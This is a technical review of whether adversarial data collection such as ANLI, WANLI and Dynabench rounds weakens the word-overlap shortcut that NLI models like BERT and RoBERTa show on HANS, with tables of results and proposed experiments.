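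Liu and colleagues don't break down their results by class or by heuristic, and overall scores can conceal a large weakness on one heuristic. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) reports that a newer network, DeBERTa-v3-large, scores 92.2% on SNLI after training on it, but 71.2% on the constituent items of HANS. If it gets at least 95% of the entailments among those items right, it gets fewer than half of the counterexamples right. That model wasn't trained on ANLI, so its scores can't replace the missing breakdown.

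*RoBERTa Large fine tuned on ANLI*, Mashiach's 2026 description of a publicly released model, also gives no HANS score. It reports 55.09% on the ANLI test set, close to Liu and colleagues' 55.21%. The HANS score would be easy to measure, since anyone can download both the model and HANS.

According to the page, the model labels 98.09% of its training pairs correctly, so it has fitted almost every counterexample in ANLI. It still gets 45% of the test pairs wrong. A model can evidently learn the right label for a counterexample without learning the distinction that makes the label right. This weakens the third step of the argument for repair, which is that training on pairs that defeat a cue makes the model rely on that cue less.

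### How WANLI was made

WANLI shows that RoBERTa-large can do much better on HANS without training on HANS-like templates, so the network itself does not limit it to the roughly 80% it reaches with ANLI.

Liu and colleagues first fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on MNLI and recorded the probability it gave to each pair's correct label after every pass through the data. They called a pair *ambiguous* if this probability varied a lot between passes, and took the most ambiguous quarter of MNLI as seeds. For each seed, they found four more pairs with the same label that the network represented similarly. They then gave all five pairs to GPT-3, a large language model from OpenAI, and had it write new pairs on the same pattern.

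One seed had a premise about islands to the south in the Sea of Marmara and a hypothesis that put the sea in the north. GPT-3 produced the premise "From the park's southern entrance, follow the avenue south to the Hotel de Ville" and a hypothesis that changed only *southern* to *northern* and *south* to *north*. The label is contradiction, and the overlap is 10/12, or 0.83.

The next stage removed copies and malformed pairs, then kept the half of the remainder that looked most ambiguous. A new pair x has no label yet, so Liu and colleagues measured how much the probability of each possible label y varied across the saved versions of the model, and took the largest value:

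σ(x) = max over y of SD_e [p_e(y | x)]

Here p_e is the probability the model gives after pass e, and SD_e is the standard deviation over the passes. Finally, two crowd workers reviewed each pair and either revised it, discarded it, or chose a label. People revised only 3.5% of the 107,885 pairs in the finished dataset, so their main contribution was the labels.

A model thus helped to select the data for both ANLI and WANLI. For most of ANLI, that model was RoBERTa-large. ANLI's writers sought pairs that a trained model got wrong for any reason, whereas WANLI started from pairs on which the model's predictions fluctuated during training. Liu and colleagues suggest that such pairs include many of the rare counterexamples in MNLI, because models take longer to learn them.

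WANLI seems to have weakened the link between similarity and entailment. Liu and colleagues used a separate network to measure how close each hypothesis is in meaning to its premise, and found that the scores for the three labels overlap much more in WANLI than in MNLI. Entailment is the label of 37% of WANLI's training pairs, so the dataset does not simply discourage that answer. But Liu and colleagues could not afford to test which stage of the procedure was responsible for the gain, because each variant would have required a new dataset.

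### What the ANLI writers attacked

ANLI may have done so little for HANS because of the kinds of examples people wrote for it. Of the development pairs that an expert classified for Nie and colleagues, 58% required outside knowledge or additional facts, such as that Rwanda has no coast. Only 23% involved "tricky" inferences, a category that covers wordplay and guesses about a writer's intentions as well as rearranged syntax. HANS needs almost no outside knowledge and consists largely of rearranged or shortened sentences. A writer who could earn the bonus with an obscure fact had no need to discover that swapping two nouns would also fool the model.

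Parrish and colleagues had linguists guide crowd workers who wrote hypotheses for magazine sentences from MNLI over five weekly rounds. The workers were not trying to fool a model. After each round, the linguists looked for gaps in the data and offered small bonuses for filling them. In the last two rounds, the bonuses were for hypotheses whose content words all came from the premise and hypotheses that shared no content words with it. A control group wrote without this guidance.

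RoBERTa-large models trained on the guided data did better than the control models on HANS's lexical-overlap and subsequence counterexamples. The effect was statistically reliable only for models that had already trained on MNLI (p ≈ 0.002 for each type). It is still notable because each group supplied only about 15,000 training pairs, less than a tenth as many as ANLI. The guided data did not improve performance on MNLI or ANLI.

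High word overlap in training pairs is not enough to remove the shortcut. Liu and colleagues' model trained on MNLI plus Tailor gained less than one point on HANS, although Tailor was meant to produce high-overlap pairs. The label also matters, because a high-overlap pair labeled as entailment supports the shortcut. One of Parrish and colleagues' examples of a hypothesis built from the premise's words is such a pair.

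### The word-overlap stress test

Nie and colleagues ran one test with "word overlap" in its name and wrote that training on ANLI "appears to be particularly useful" for it, but adding ANLI did not improve RoBERTa's scores. RoBERTa trained on SNLI, MNLI and FEVER-NLI scored 67.9% on the version with genres from MNLI's training data and 66.2% on the version with new genres. After adding ANLI, it scored 67.4% and 65.6%. These drops are too small to be meaningful, since Zhou and colleagues found a standard deviation of 1.7 points between runs on this test. All the transformers beat the 50% scored by an older network, which may be what Nie and colleagues had in mind, but RoBERTa had already done so without ANLI.

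The same ten runs also help check the numerical-reasoning result, the best evidence of repair. Scores on that test varied even more, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points. But the 18.5-point gain after adding ANLI is about two and a half times the standard deviation expected for the difference between two single runs, so it is probably real.

Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, built the word-overlap test by adding "and true is true" to the end of every hypothesis in MNLI's development set. The phrase is always true, so the correct label stays the same. One premise is "Possibly no other country has had such a turbulent history", and its altered hypothesis is "The country's history has been turbulent and true is true."

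The addition lowers overlap, in this example from 3/6 to 3/9 by the formula used throughout, because *and*, *true* and *is* do not occur in the premise. McCoy and colleagues point out this contrast with HANS. Naik and colleagues had found two related errors in an earlier model: it predicted entailment for unrelated sentences with many shared words, and neutral for entailments with few shared words. The test by Naik and colleagues mainly probes the second error, while HANS probes the first.

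The stress test also moves nearly every pair out of the overlap range where Rajaee and colleagues found the bias. For example, adding three new words to a hypothesis with ten distinct words and complete overlap lowers its overlap to 10/13, or 0.77. A good score on the test would therefore be weak evidence about how a model handles complete overlap. RoBERTa does poorly even on this test, scoring about 23 points lower than on ordinary MNLI pairs when a phrase that doesn't change the meaning is added, whether or not it was trained on ANLI.

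Reducing overlap doesn't always make a model less likely to predict "entailment". Bhargava and colleagues took MNLI pairs that were hard for BERT-base and RoBERTa-base and introduced random spelling errors into 30% of the content words, which left fewer exact matches. RoBERTa's accuracy on entailments rose by 12 to 20 points, depending on the type of error, while its accuracy on contradictions fell by 8 to 18 points. Perhaps the misspellings hid subtle evidence against entailment, so the model relied on the words that still matched. If so, a model can learn to reject many counterexamples and still rely on shared words to predict "entailment" when the other evidence is unclear.

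## The objection that the overlap test misleads

RoBERTa-large's errors on HANS are evidence against adversarial collection only if the overlap shortcut causes them. Joshi, Pan and He (2022) give the best reason to doubt that it does in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* They fine-tuned two models on MNLI and tested each on two sets of high-overlap pairs: HANS, and pairs from MNLI's development set in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words occur in the premise. The table gives accuracy in percent.

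| Model | HANS entailments | HANS counterexamples | MNLI high-overlap entailments | MNLI high-overlap counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 99.2 | 12.9 | 96.4 | 82.5 |
| RoBERTa-large | 99.9 | 56.2 | 97.1 | 93.6 |

RoBERTa-large looks badly biased on HANS and almost unbiased on MNLI. A model that answered "entailment" whenever overlap was high would fail on both.

Joshi and colleagues think the difference arises because HANS counterexamples also require linguistic knowledge that MNLI rarely exercises. To recognize that "The senators were helped by the managers" does not entail "The senators helped the managers", a model must have learned how the passive works. To recognize that "Probably the artists saw the authors" does not entail "The artists saw the authors", it must have learned that adverbs of probability make a claim less certain. A model without this knowledge could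 fail on either pair even if it doesn't rely on word overlap.

*Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* (Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues, 2019) states the general principle behind this objection, that a test is fair only if the training data are enough to determine the right answers. The paper treats a task as a tree of small functions, each combining the results of those below it. The data are enough if they show every function with every input it can receive. In the paper's toy example, a learner evaluates eight logical formulas built from "if … then" and negation. Four of the formulas are enough for training because they cover all four combinations of true and false for "if … then" and both inputs for negation.

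Nobody has shown that HANS is fair in this sense to a model trained on MNLI. McCoy and colleagues chose verbs that MNLI uses in the right grammatical patterns, but seeing a passive verb in training doesn't teach a model which inferences the passive allows. MNLI does contain 261 complete-overlap counterexamples, but in 133 of them the premise has a negation that the hypothesis lacks ("I don't care", "I care"), so a model can handle those by learning about *not* without learning anything about word order.

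Fair data may not be enough either. Geiger and colleagues built artificial NLI datasets that met their own definition of fairness, but the standard architectures they tried still failed to generalise as required. Those architectures predate the transformers discussed here.

### Why a model should not ignore overlap

Joshi and colleagues also argue that researchers use "spurious feature" for two different things. In a film review that begins "Spielberg's new film is brilliant", the director's name is irrelevant, because any other name would leave the sentiment unchanged. By contrast, a reader needs the *not* in "The differential will not grow" to decide whether the sentence contradicts a premise, even though that word alone doesn't settle the question.

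They define the difference with two probabilities from the theory of causation. Take a feature X with value x, a label y, and the rest of the example c:

probability of necessity = P(the label changes if X changes | X = x, label = y, c)

probability of sufficiency = P(the label becomes y if X is set to x | X ≠ x, label ≠ y, c)

Averaged over contexts, the director's name has probabilities of necessity and sufficiency close to zero. Negation has a high probability of necessity for contradiction but a low probability of sufficiency.

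Like negation, word overlap is information that a model generally needs but cannot rely on alone. The premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor". Replacing one shared word, as in "The teacher paid the doctor" or "The actor liked the doctor", usually removes the entailment, though it survives a harmless change such as "An actor paid the doctor". A model that ignored which words the sentences share could not distinguish the actor from the teacher, so it would get one of those pairs wrong. But a model that used only overlap would also accept "The doctor paid the actor", which has complete overlap and does not follow. Overlap is necessary only on average, since some entailed sentences share no words with their premises.

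Two experiments with RoBERTa-large support this classification. In one, Joshi and colleagues trained the model only on high-overlap MNLI pairs, with the three labels equally common, so overlap did not predict the label. The model still did poorly on low-overlap pairs, especially entailments. In the other, they repeated the experiment with an irrelevant feature, a "!!" added to some hypotheses, and accuracy barely differed between pairs with and without it.

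In the other experiment, they repeatedly removed from the model's internal representation the information a simple classifier could use to detect overlap. Accuracy then fell sharply on high-overlap counterexamples, the pairs on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. If overlap information were only harmful, removing it should have raised accuracy on these pairs. The procedure may have destroyed other information too, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a good model would ignore shared words.

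A model is at fault when it relies on overlap even though word order or a word like *probably* should have changed its answer. The fact that overlap affects its predictions is not evidence of this fault.

### Accuracy by degree of overlap

The comparison between HANS and MNLI is imperfect because every HANS pair has complete overlap, while the MNLI subset starts at 80%. The full SNLI results from Rajaee and colleagues separate these two levels. Each cell gives accuracy on entailments, then on all other pairs.

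| Overlap | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 99.7 / 13.3 | 99.7 / 17.6 |
| 0.8 to below 1 | 92.9 / 83.0 | 95.9 / 92.7 |
| 0.6 to below 0.8 | 85.2 / 86.2 | 91.5 / 84.5 |
| 0.4 to below 0.6 | 74.2 / 91.9 | 85.8 / 90.2 |
| 0.2 to below 0.4 | 64.5 / 95.1 | 78.5 / 93.8 |
| Above 0 to below 0.2 | 55.5 / 96.7 | 68.6 / 96.0 |
| None | 61.6 / 95.2 | 77.2 / 93.6 |

BERT-base gets 83.0% of the counterexamples right when overlap is just below complete, close to the 82.5% that Joshi and colleagues found on their MNLI subset. This suggests that most pairs in their subset have a word in the hypothesis that isn't in the premise. McCoy and colleagues counted 261 counterexamples with complete overlap in about 393,000 training pairs. At that rate, a development set of 9,815 pairs would contain only six or seven. Rajaee and colleagues count more, but even among the hard MNLI pairs they examined,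 only 12% of the counterexamples with overlap of 0.8 or more had complete overlap. Much of the difference between 56.2% and 93.6% may therefore come from whether the overlap is complete or nearly complete, rather than from whether the grammar is unfamiliar or familiar.

The new word can also give the answer away, as in the wheelchair example. In one MNLI pair, though, the new word is uninformative. In the premise, Ca'daan leaves a horse called Whitebelly behind and borrows another called Gray Cloud, and the hypothesis swaps the two horses. Only *kept* is new, so the overlap is 11/12. McCoy, Min and Linzen trained BERT-base on MNLI 100 times for *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), and all 100 models got this pair wrong.

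SNLI's captions are ordinary sentences written by people, so the 13.3% and 17.6% results at complete overlap are also evidence, though not decisive, against the view that HANS's odd templates cause the failure. Rajaee and colleagues warn that SNLI has noisy examples, especially among these rare pairs. If an entailment pair were mislabelled as non-entailment, a model that correctly predicted entailment would be marked wrong.

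They also find what they call the *reverse bias* at low overlap. When overlap is above 0 and below 0.2, BERT-base labels 96.7% of non-entailments correctly but only 55.5% of entailments. Part of this gap is surely due to how hard the entailments are. One describes young people playing poker at a table as youthful human beings gathered around a flat surface for a card game, and "neutral" is a reasonable answer for a model that misses the paraphrase. The objection to HANS applies here too, since a model can fail on hard low-overlap entailments without relying on low overlap.

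This report has so far defined the shortcut as predicting entailment because overlap is high. "High" should mean complete or nearly so, because the preference for entailment mostly disappears once the hypothesis contains an informative new word. The shortcut also seems to include rejecting entailments because overlap is low, which HANS can't detect because it contains no low-overlap pairs.

Rajaee and colleagues tried a method that trains BERT alongside a deliberately weak model, so that BERT gets less credit for what the weak model already handles easily. Accuracy on HANS counterexamples rose from 29.3% to 62.2%, but accuracy on HANS entailments fell from 98.5% to 71.6%, so overall accuracy rose only three points. Most of the apparent repair came from BERT answering "non-entailment" more often, and neither this method nor two others they tried did much to reduce the reverse bias.

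### Variation between training runs

McCoy and colleagues trained 100 models from the same pretrained weights on the same MNLI examples, varying only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the small output layer. The models all scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, but their scores on the lexical-overlap counterexamples in HANS ranged from 5% to 55%.

| Lexical-overlap counterexamples | Lowest run | Mean | Highest run |
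|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Prepositional phrase | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Relative clause | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| Conjunction | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive | 0% | 1% | 4% |

This spread is a problem for the simplest form of the objection. If BERT failed on swapped subjects and objects because neither pretraining nor MNLI had taught it the difference, no run should have got two thirds of them right. The better runs were not just more reluctant to answer "entailment", because every run scored at least 93% on the lexical-overlap entailments. The necessary information must have been available to all 100 models, but many of them did not use it. No run got more than 4% of the passive counterexamples right, however, which is what one would expect if the knowledge was missing.

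*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) adds evidence that the good and bad runs differ in kind. It took the five best and five worst of these models on the lexical-overlap counterexamples and blended the weights of pairs of models in varying proportions. Blending two poor models did little harm to performance, but blends of a good and a poor model tended to do much worse than either. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes the good models as using syntax and the poor ones as treating a sentence much like a bag of words.

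A low HANS score may therefore be informative about one trained model but provide little evidence about its training data. Laboratories also get different results with BERT-base, as they do with RoBERTa-large. Bhargava and colleagues note published HANS accuracies from 50.0% to 62.5% for BERT-base, while models trained with their own program averaged 69% over 16 runs.

### Out-of-distribution tests in question answering

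Results can depend as much on the choice of test as on the choice of run. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) studied models trained on the SQuAD dataset to answer questions by picking out a span of text. For each of five known shortcuts, the researchers divided SQuAD's validation questions into those the shortcut solves and those it does not, and measured how much accuracy dropped on the second group. They then checked whether ranking models by accuracy on other datasets gave the same order as ranking them by these drops.

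They used Kendall's τ to measure agreement between rankings, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. It was 0.81 for the TriviaQA dataset but only 0.25 for SearchQA and 0.09 for NaturalQuestions. SQuAD's own validation set, which is not an out-of-distribution test, reached 0.70. Choosing the top model by the wrong dataset could mean choosing one that depended 23% more on shortcuts.

One reason is that the outside datasets contain the same shortcuts. Models trained on TriviaQA or SearchQA relied on them about five times as much as a model trained on SQuAD did. But TriviaQA was the best dataset for exposing these shortcuts, so how well a dataset works for training is a poor guide to its usefulness for testing.

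This criticism does not apply to HANS, because half its pairs are built so that the shortcut gives the wrong answer. It applies more to the ANLI test set, whose pairs have in common only that they fooled a model. Štefánik and colleagues did not extend their study to NLI, where they could identify only three known shortcuts, but their method of splitting one familiar dataset would be easy to apply there. The method is close to what was done with high-overlap pairs from MNLI and SNLI, and it avoids changing the grammar and the overlap at the same time.

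### The direction of the errors

Defenders of HANS can reply that a model that didn't understand a construction could err in either direction. Based on the accuracies in the first table, RoBERTa-large wrongly answers "entailment" on about 6,570 HANS pairs and wrongly rejects an entailment on about 15. A lack of understanding alone wouldn't explain this imbalance. Human errors on HANS, as reported earlier, are split almost evenly between the two types.

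Before BERT learns the task, it errs about equally often on entailments and counterexamples. Rajaee and colleagues gave the pretrained model each HANS premise and hypothesis with a gap between them, and had it fill the gap with *yes*, *maybe* or *no*. It got 57.5% of the entailments and 53.1% of the counterexamples right, little better than guessing. After fine-tuning on 32 examples, those figures were 98.3% and 3.3%. The fine-tuning mainly gave BERT a default answer, entailment, because so few examples can't have taught it much English or made it forget much.

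The sentences themselves also don't push every model towards "entailment". *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports HANS results for a much larger model that saw 32 worked examples in its prompt and had no fine-tuning. After the researchers shifted its predictions to offset a general preference for one label, it got 94.7% of the passive counterexamples right but only 74.6% of the entailed passives. For conjunctions, the figures were 99.3% and 45.6%. The model therefore erred more often towards "non-entailment" on these constructions, though its prompt examples came from HANS's own training set, so the results don't show what it would do without them.

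I think the reply defeats the claim that models fail on HANS merely because they are confused.

A subtler version of the objection is harder to answer. A model that can't work out the right label may fall back on the one that was usually right in training. Of the complete-overlap pairs that McCoy and colleagues counted in MNLI, 89% fit the shortcut, so "entailment" is the sensible guess. BERT seems to have done this with passives. Across the 100 runs, it labelled nearly every passive pair as entailment, whether or not that was correct, which suggests that it lacked the knowledge to judge them and relied on overlap instead.

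HANS alone can't show that the default depends on overlap, because a model that answered "entailment" to any puzzling sentence would get the same scores. The reverse bias supports the defenders here, because the same kinds of model err mostly towards non-entailment at low overlap, which suggests that their default changes with the number of shared words. The misspelling experiment by Bhargava and colleagues is harder to reconcile with this, since predictions moved towards entailment even though there were fewer exact matches.

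The direction of the errors is thus good evidence that overlap influences the answer, but it does not show whether overlap overrides knowledge a model has or substitutes for knowledge it lacks. Some runs succeeded on swapped subjects and objects, which suggests that overlap overrides knowledge in that case, while the failure of every run on passives suggests that the knowledge is missing.

### A test that would separate the two accounts

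Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) came close to such a test in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*. They reasoned that if BERT already represents syntax but doesn't connect it to inference, a few examples of one construction should improve others too, whereas if it lacks those representations, each construction should need its own training. Adding pairs with subject and object swapped helped greatly with relative clauses but very little with passives, so each explanation seems right for some constructions.

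However, those added pairs were counterexamples to the shortcut, so they could have both taught grammar and discouraged reliance on overlap. *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Schwartz and Smith, 2019) proposes a method for diagnosing failures that has the same problem. The method fine-tunes a model on a few examples from the difficult test and checks whether the performance gap between the original and difficult tests closes. If it does, that suggests the training data lacked something, but the omission could have led to either missing knowledge or a shortcut.

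Their results also show that a high test score can be misleading. On the numerical-reasoning stress test, where ANLI seemed to help most, three simple rules score above 80%. RoBERTa's 80.6% after training on ANLI may therefore reflect less arithmetic ability than it appeared to.

A cleaner test would vary grammar and overlap independently. Take the premise "The senators were helped by the managers" and two hypotheses, "The managers helped the senators" and "The senators helped the managers". Both have complete overlap, and only the first follows. Three measurements would then be useful:

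1. **Ranking.** Record how often the model gives the true hypothesis a higher probability of entailment than the false one, whatever labels it assigns. A general preference for "entailment" can't affect this comparison.
2. **Rewording.** Replace *helped* with *assisted* in both hypotheses, which lowers overlap from 1 to 3/4 without changing the grammar. Active premises would serve as a check that the model knows the synonym.
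3. **Teaching the construction.** Fine-tune on passive pairs with both labels, all reworded so that none has complete overlap, and then return to the original pairs.

| Measurement | If knowledge of the passive is missing | If overlap overrides that knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Right about half the time | Right well over half the time, though both hypotheses get the label "entailment" |
| Rewording | Ranking stays near half | False hypotheses are rejected much more often |
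| Teaching the construction | Large gain at complete overlap | Little gain at complete overlap |

A ranking near half would still be ambiguous on its own, because fine-tuning can teach a model to discard word order that it could otherwise use. The third measurement is therefore needed, and the test should cover several constructions.

Running it on RoBERTa-large with and without ANLI, over perhaps ten training runs each, would directly test whether adversarial collection weakens the shortcut. Training on ANLI might reduce the model's reliance on shared words without teaching it the grammar that HANS requires, in which case HANS accuracy would hardly change.

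## Whether more rounds of collection would remove the shortcut

ANLI had only three rounds, so its small effect on HANS could mean that collection stopped too early. When it released the dataset, Meta AI (2020) described the method as open-ended and said that if a model "learns a bias, we can add a new round of examples". Testing this requires many more rounds and a comparison group that writes examples without a model, and ANLI had neither. The Dynabench team helped run two later studies, one with only the comparison group and one with both.

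### One randomised round in question answering

In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) studied models that answer questions by picking out words from a passage. They randomly assigned crowd workers to three groups. One group tried to fool BERT-large, another tried to fool ELECTRA-large (a similar pretrained network), and the third wrote questions without a model. All three groups used the same 10,000 passages, each the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article, and workers earned $0.75 for writing five questions about a passage. Workers facing a model earned another $0.15 for each question it got wrong, which could double their pay. The study had 741 question writers, took seven months and cost about $50,000.

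The researchers then built three training sets that differed only in how people had written the questions. For each passage on which someone had fooled BERT, the first set contained the questions that fooled it. The second contained the same number of questions, chosen at random from all the adversarial attempts on that passage, successful or not. The third contained the same number of questions written without a model. Each set had about 11,300 questions. The researchers built three more sets in the same way for ELECTRA.

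The table shows the percentage of RoBERTa-large's answers that matched exactly after training on the BERT sets. The figures are averages calculated from the paper's results for three adversarial tests from earlier work and twelve other datasets. For the last column, the training data also included 23,100 ordinary questions.

| Training questions | Adversarial tests | Other datasets | Other datasets, with ordinary questions added |
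|---|---|---|---|
| Written without a model | 24.3 | 43.9 | 47.7 |
| Random sample of adversarial attempts | 33.5 | 42.6 | 47.0 |
| Only attempts that fooled BERT | 32.8 | 38.0 | 42.2 |

Training on adversarial questions raised RoBERTa's scores on adversarial tests by about nine points and lowered them elsewhere. On eleven of the twelve other datasets, RoBERTa scored lower after training on questions that had fooled BERT than after training on ordinary questions, which were written without a model. The exception was DROP, which is also adversarial. Mixing in ordinary questions, as Kiela and colleagues recommended, nearly closed the gap for the random sample but not for the questions that had fooled BERT. Adding 11,300 of those questions to the ordinary ones lowered RoBERTa's average below the 46.6% it reached with the ordinary questions alone.

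This seems to conflict with ANLI, where verified errors were much more useful for training than failed attempts. But Nie and colleagues tested only on verified errors. On the question-answering study's equivalent test, which used questions that had fooled BERT, training on successful attempts beat training on the random sample by just 1.2 points (49.2% against 48.0%). Most of the benefit came from people trying to fool a model, whether or not they succeeded.

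The bonus also changed what people asked. Each BERT development set has roughly 1,130 questions. In the set written without a model, 148 questions began with "when", compared with 103 in the random adversarial sample and 50 in the set of questions that fooled BERT. Workers probably noticed that BERT was good at dates and asked about other things. In samples of 100 questions, numerical reasoning was more common in both adversarial sets (18 and 11) than in the ordinary one (7). Writers also favoured numbers in ANLI. Kaushik and colleagues suggest giving workers existing questions to edit, which would limit this shift.

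The drift probably does the most damage when there is only one round, though. If writers stop using dates because BERT handles them well, and the next model loses that ability, writers have a reason to use dates again. Over enough rounds, they might cover most of what matters.

### Twenty rounds on ten premises

Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, tested this idea on NLI. They made twenty rounds affordable by using only ten premises, each a paragraph long, so that writers could explore the same small territory again and again. They started from a RoBERTa-large model already fine-tuned on SNLI and MNLI and collected about 11,000 hypotheses in each of three arms:

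- In the **no-model** arm, people wrote hypotheses without seeing any predictions.
- In the **fixed-model** arm, they tried to fool the starting model in all twenty rounds.
- In the **updated-model** arm, the target was retrained after each round on what people had written so far.

The fixed-model arm separates the effect of collecting examples against a model from the effect of updating that model. Only the third arm follows the procedure that was supposed to make biases fade.

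The main test had about 1,000 items written by experts. The model from the updated arm got 84.4% of them right, with 26% fewer errors than the model from the no-model arm. The no-model arm's accuracy was therefore about 79%. The difference of roughly 5.5 points is more than three times the standard error for a test of this size. People got 93.2%, so updating the target closed a little over a third of the gap between the no-model arm and human accuracy.

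The advantage did not appear in the first four rounds, when the no-model arm was ahead. This fits what Kaushik and colleagues found after one round, and it suggests that short studies may underestimate the method. But the rounds differ too much in size to conclude that ANLI stopped one or two rounds too soon. Each round here produced about 550 hypotheses per arm, whereas ANLI's first round produced almost 17,000 training pairs.

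The overlap shortcut appears to have remained in the models from all three arms. Wallace and colleagues also tested the models on HANS and on MNLI-mismatched, the part of MNLI's evaluation data with genres absent from its training set. The models from all three arms and the starting model had comparable accuracy on both. The paper gives no figures for this comparison. HANS scores for RoBERTa-large vary by about a point between training runs, so "comparable" could cover a real difference of two or three points, and an overall score could hide a shift between entailments and counterexamples. But a model that had lost the shortcut would have gained far more than that, because RoBERTa-large normally starts in the high seventies on HANS and gets only around 60% of the counterexamples right.

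### The overlap cue in the new data

One possible explanation is that the writers never attacked the shortcut, and that the new data contained the same cue as the old. The paper's tables make it possible to check. They give the share of entailments among pairs in which more than 90% of the hypothesis's words come from the premise. That share means little on its own, because the arms also differ in how many entailments they contain overall. The useful quantity is the difference between the two:

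excess = P(entailment | overlap > 0.9) − P(entailment)

If overlap carries no information about the label, the excess is zero.

| Arm | Entailments among high-overlap pairs | Entailments among all pairs | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 54.2% | 41.5% | 12.7 points |
| Fixed model | 49.2% | 43.7% | 5.5 points |
| Updated model | 47.3% | 45.4% | 1.9 points |

The cue is clearly present in the no-model arm and almost absent from the updated-model arm, and this difference is probably too large to be chance. If each arm had 700 high-overlap pairs, for example, the standard error of the difference would be under three points, while the observed difference is 10.8 points. The difference between the fixed-model and updated-model arms is less certain.

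Adversarial collection changed the data much as its proponents expected. Writers facing a model that kept learning produced a dataset in which high word overlap hardly predicts entailment, without being told to target overlap. But the model trained on that dataset did no better on HANS than the model they started with.

The excess measures whether a model without the shortcut would learn it from the new training data. Here the starting model had already learned it from MNLI, so how often the shortcut fails on the new data matters more. A model that answered "entailment" to every high-overlap pair would be wrong on 45.8% of them in the no-model arm, 50.8% in the fixed-model arm and 52.7% in the updated-model arm. These rates are similar, which makes the arms' similar HANS scores less surprising. But they are all far higher than in MNLI, where the shortcut fails on only about 11% of the complete-overlap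 pairs, so it is puzzling that none of the arms improved on the starting model.

### Why HANS accuracy did not move

The small amount of data may partly explain why the shortcut remains, but it can't be the whole explanation. Each arm had about 7,000 training examples, compared with roughly 943,000 pairs in SNLI and MNLI. But in the study where linguists guided crowd workers, about 15,000 pairs, only twice as many as each arm had, were enough to improve performance on two of the three kinds of HANS counterexample in models already trained on MNLI.

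The ten premises seem a more likely cause. A model that has seen hundreds of hypotheses about the same paragraph can learn what that paragraph says, and then reject a false hypothesis because it contradicts the paragraph. It gets the right label on a high-overlap counterexample without learning anything general about word order. Having learned those paragraphs doesn't help when the premise is a new sentence about a lawyer and an actor. The flat result on MNLI-mismatched fits this explanation too, although the starting model was probably already so good at MNLI that it had little room to improve.

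Overlap also works differently in long premises. HANS premises are single sentences, but in a paragraph the overlapping words can be scattered over several sentences, and the hypothesis may be false because it gives one person's job to another. The 90% threshold also admits hypotheses with a new word, and in the SNLI results from Rajaee and colleagues, one informative new word was enough to remove most of the bias. Most of the counterexamples in the new data may therefore have been of a kind that the starting model could already handle, or could learn to handle while still using the shortcut at complete overlap.

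Finally, some HANS items, such as the passives, may require grammatical knowledge that the model doesn't learn from ten paragraphs. This would explain part of the missing improvement even if the model relied less on overlap than before.

A larger experiment could distinguish these explanations. Spreading the same 11,000 hypotheses over several thousand short premises should raise HANS accuracy in all three arms if the problem is the number of premises, but not if the knowledge is missing. The study is strong evidence that twenty rounds on a narrow set of premises don't remove the shortcut, but much weaker evidence about twenty rounds at the scale of ANLI.

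### Where later rounds did carry over

The hate speech project mentioned earlier is the best example of rounds that improved results on an outside test. Vidgen and colleagues (2020) report in *Learning from the Worst* that accuracy on HateCheck, whose test cases are also mostly built from templates, rose from 60% for the first target model to about 95% for the last. The second model got 91% of the hateful cases right but only 67% of the harmless ones, fewer than the first model. If the project had stopped there, the method would have seemed only to make a classifier more likely to label text hateful. The final model got 95% of the hateful cases and 93% of the harmless ones right.

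But the writers had help beyond the edited opposite-label entries. In the second round, the researchers gave them a list of "pivots", ways of tricking a model taken from earlier work, so someone had already decided which weaknesses mattered. Vidgen and colleagues warn that the pivots exploit weaknesses similar to those that HateCheck tests for. In the third and fourth rounds, the writers took their ideas from real hateful content online. For the overlap shortcut, the equivalent of the pivots would be to ask writers for hypotheses that rearrange the premise's words, and it is hard to say how much writing against a live model would then add.

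The rate at which writers fooled the model also levelled off, falling from 54.7% to 34.3%, then to 27.8% and 27.7%. The writers were getting better at the task, so the model may still have been improving when the rate was flat.

### A theory of stalled progress

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt's theory, cited earlier as a reason for optimism, also explains how a weakness can survive any number of rounds. Each model trains on an equal mixture of the original data and the errors from each earlier round. Suppose its error rate on that mixture is at most ε.

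After two rounds of errors, the mixture has three equal parts. A model with an overall error rate of ε could put all its errors in one part, where its error rate would then be 3ε. With E₀, E₁ and E₂ as the error sets of the first three models, and original data that match the examples of interest, this gives a limit on how often a majority vote is wrong:

P(vote wrong) ≤ P(E₀ ∩ E₁) + P(E₀ ∩ E₂) + P(E₁ ∩ E₂) ≤ 2ε² + 3ε² + 6ε² = 11ε²

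For ε = 5%, that is 2.75%, a real improvement. But as rounds are added, each one makes up a smaller share of the data. With twenty equal parts, a model could forget what it learned from one earlier round, get every example in that part wrong, and still meet its target error rate of 5% if it got all the others right.

Shirali and colleagues then prove that more rounds may not help. For any number of rounds from three up, and any weighting of the data or votes, there are cases where the vote is still wrong at least ε²/8 of the time. In their construction, every model fails on the same small group of examples, plus a larger group that differs from model to model. For the first 2/ε rounds (40 rounds if ε is 5%), the shared group makes up at most a fraction ε/2 of each model's errors. Writers who report errors in proportion to how common they are therefore rarely report errors from the shared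 group, and the next model can keep failing there without its error rate exceeding ε. Voting doesn't correct these errors because all the models give the same wrong answers.

High-overlap counterexamples could easily be a group of this kind. They are rare in ordinary NLI data, and writers have many other ways to fool a model. If these counterexamples made up 2% of the errors that writers found in each round, the procedure would not force a model to get them right.

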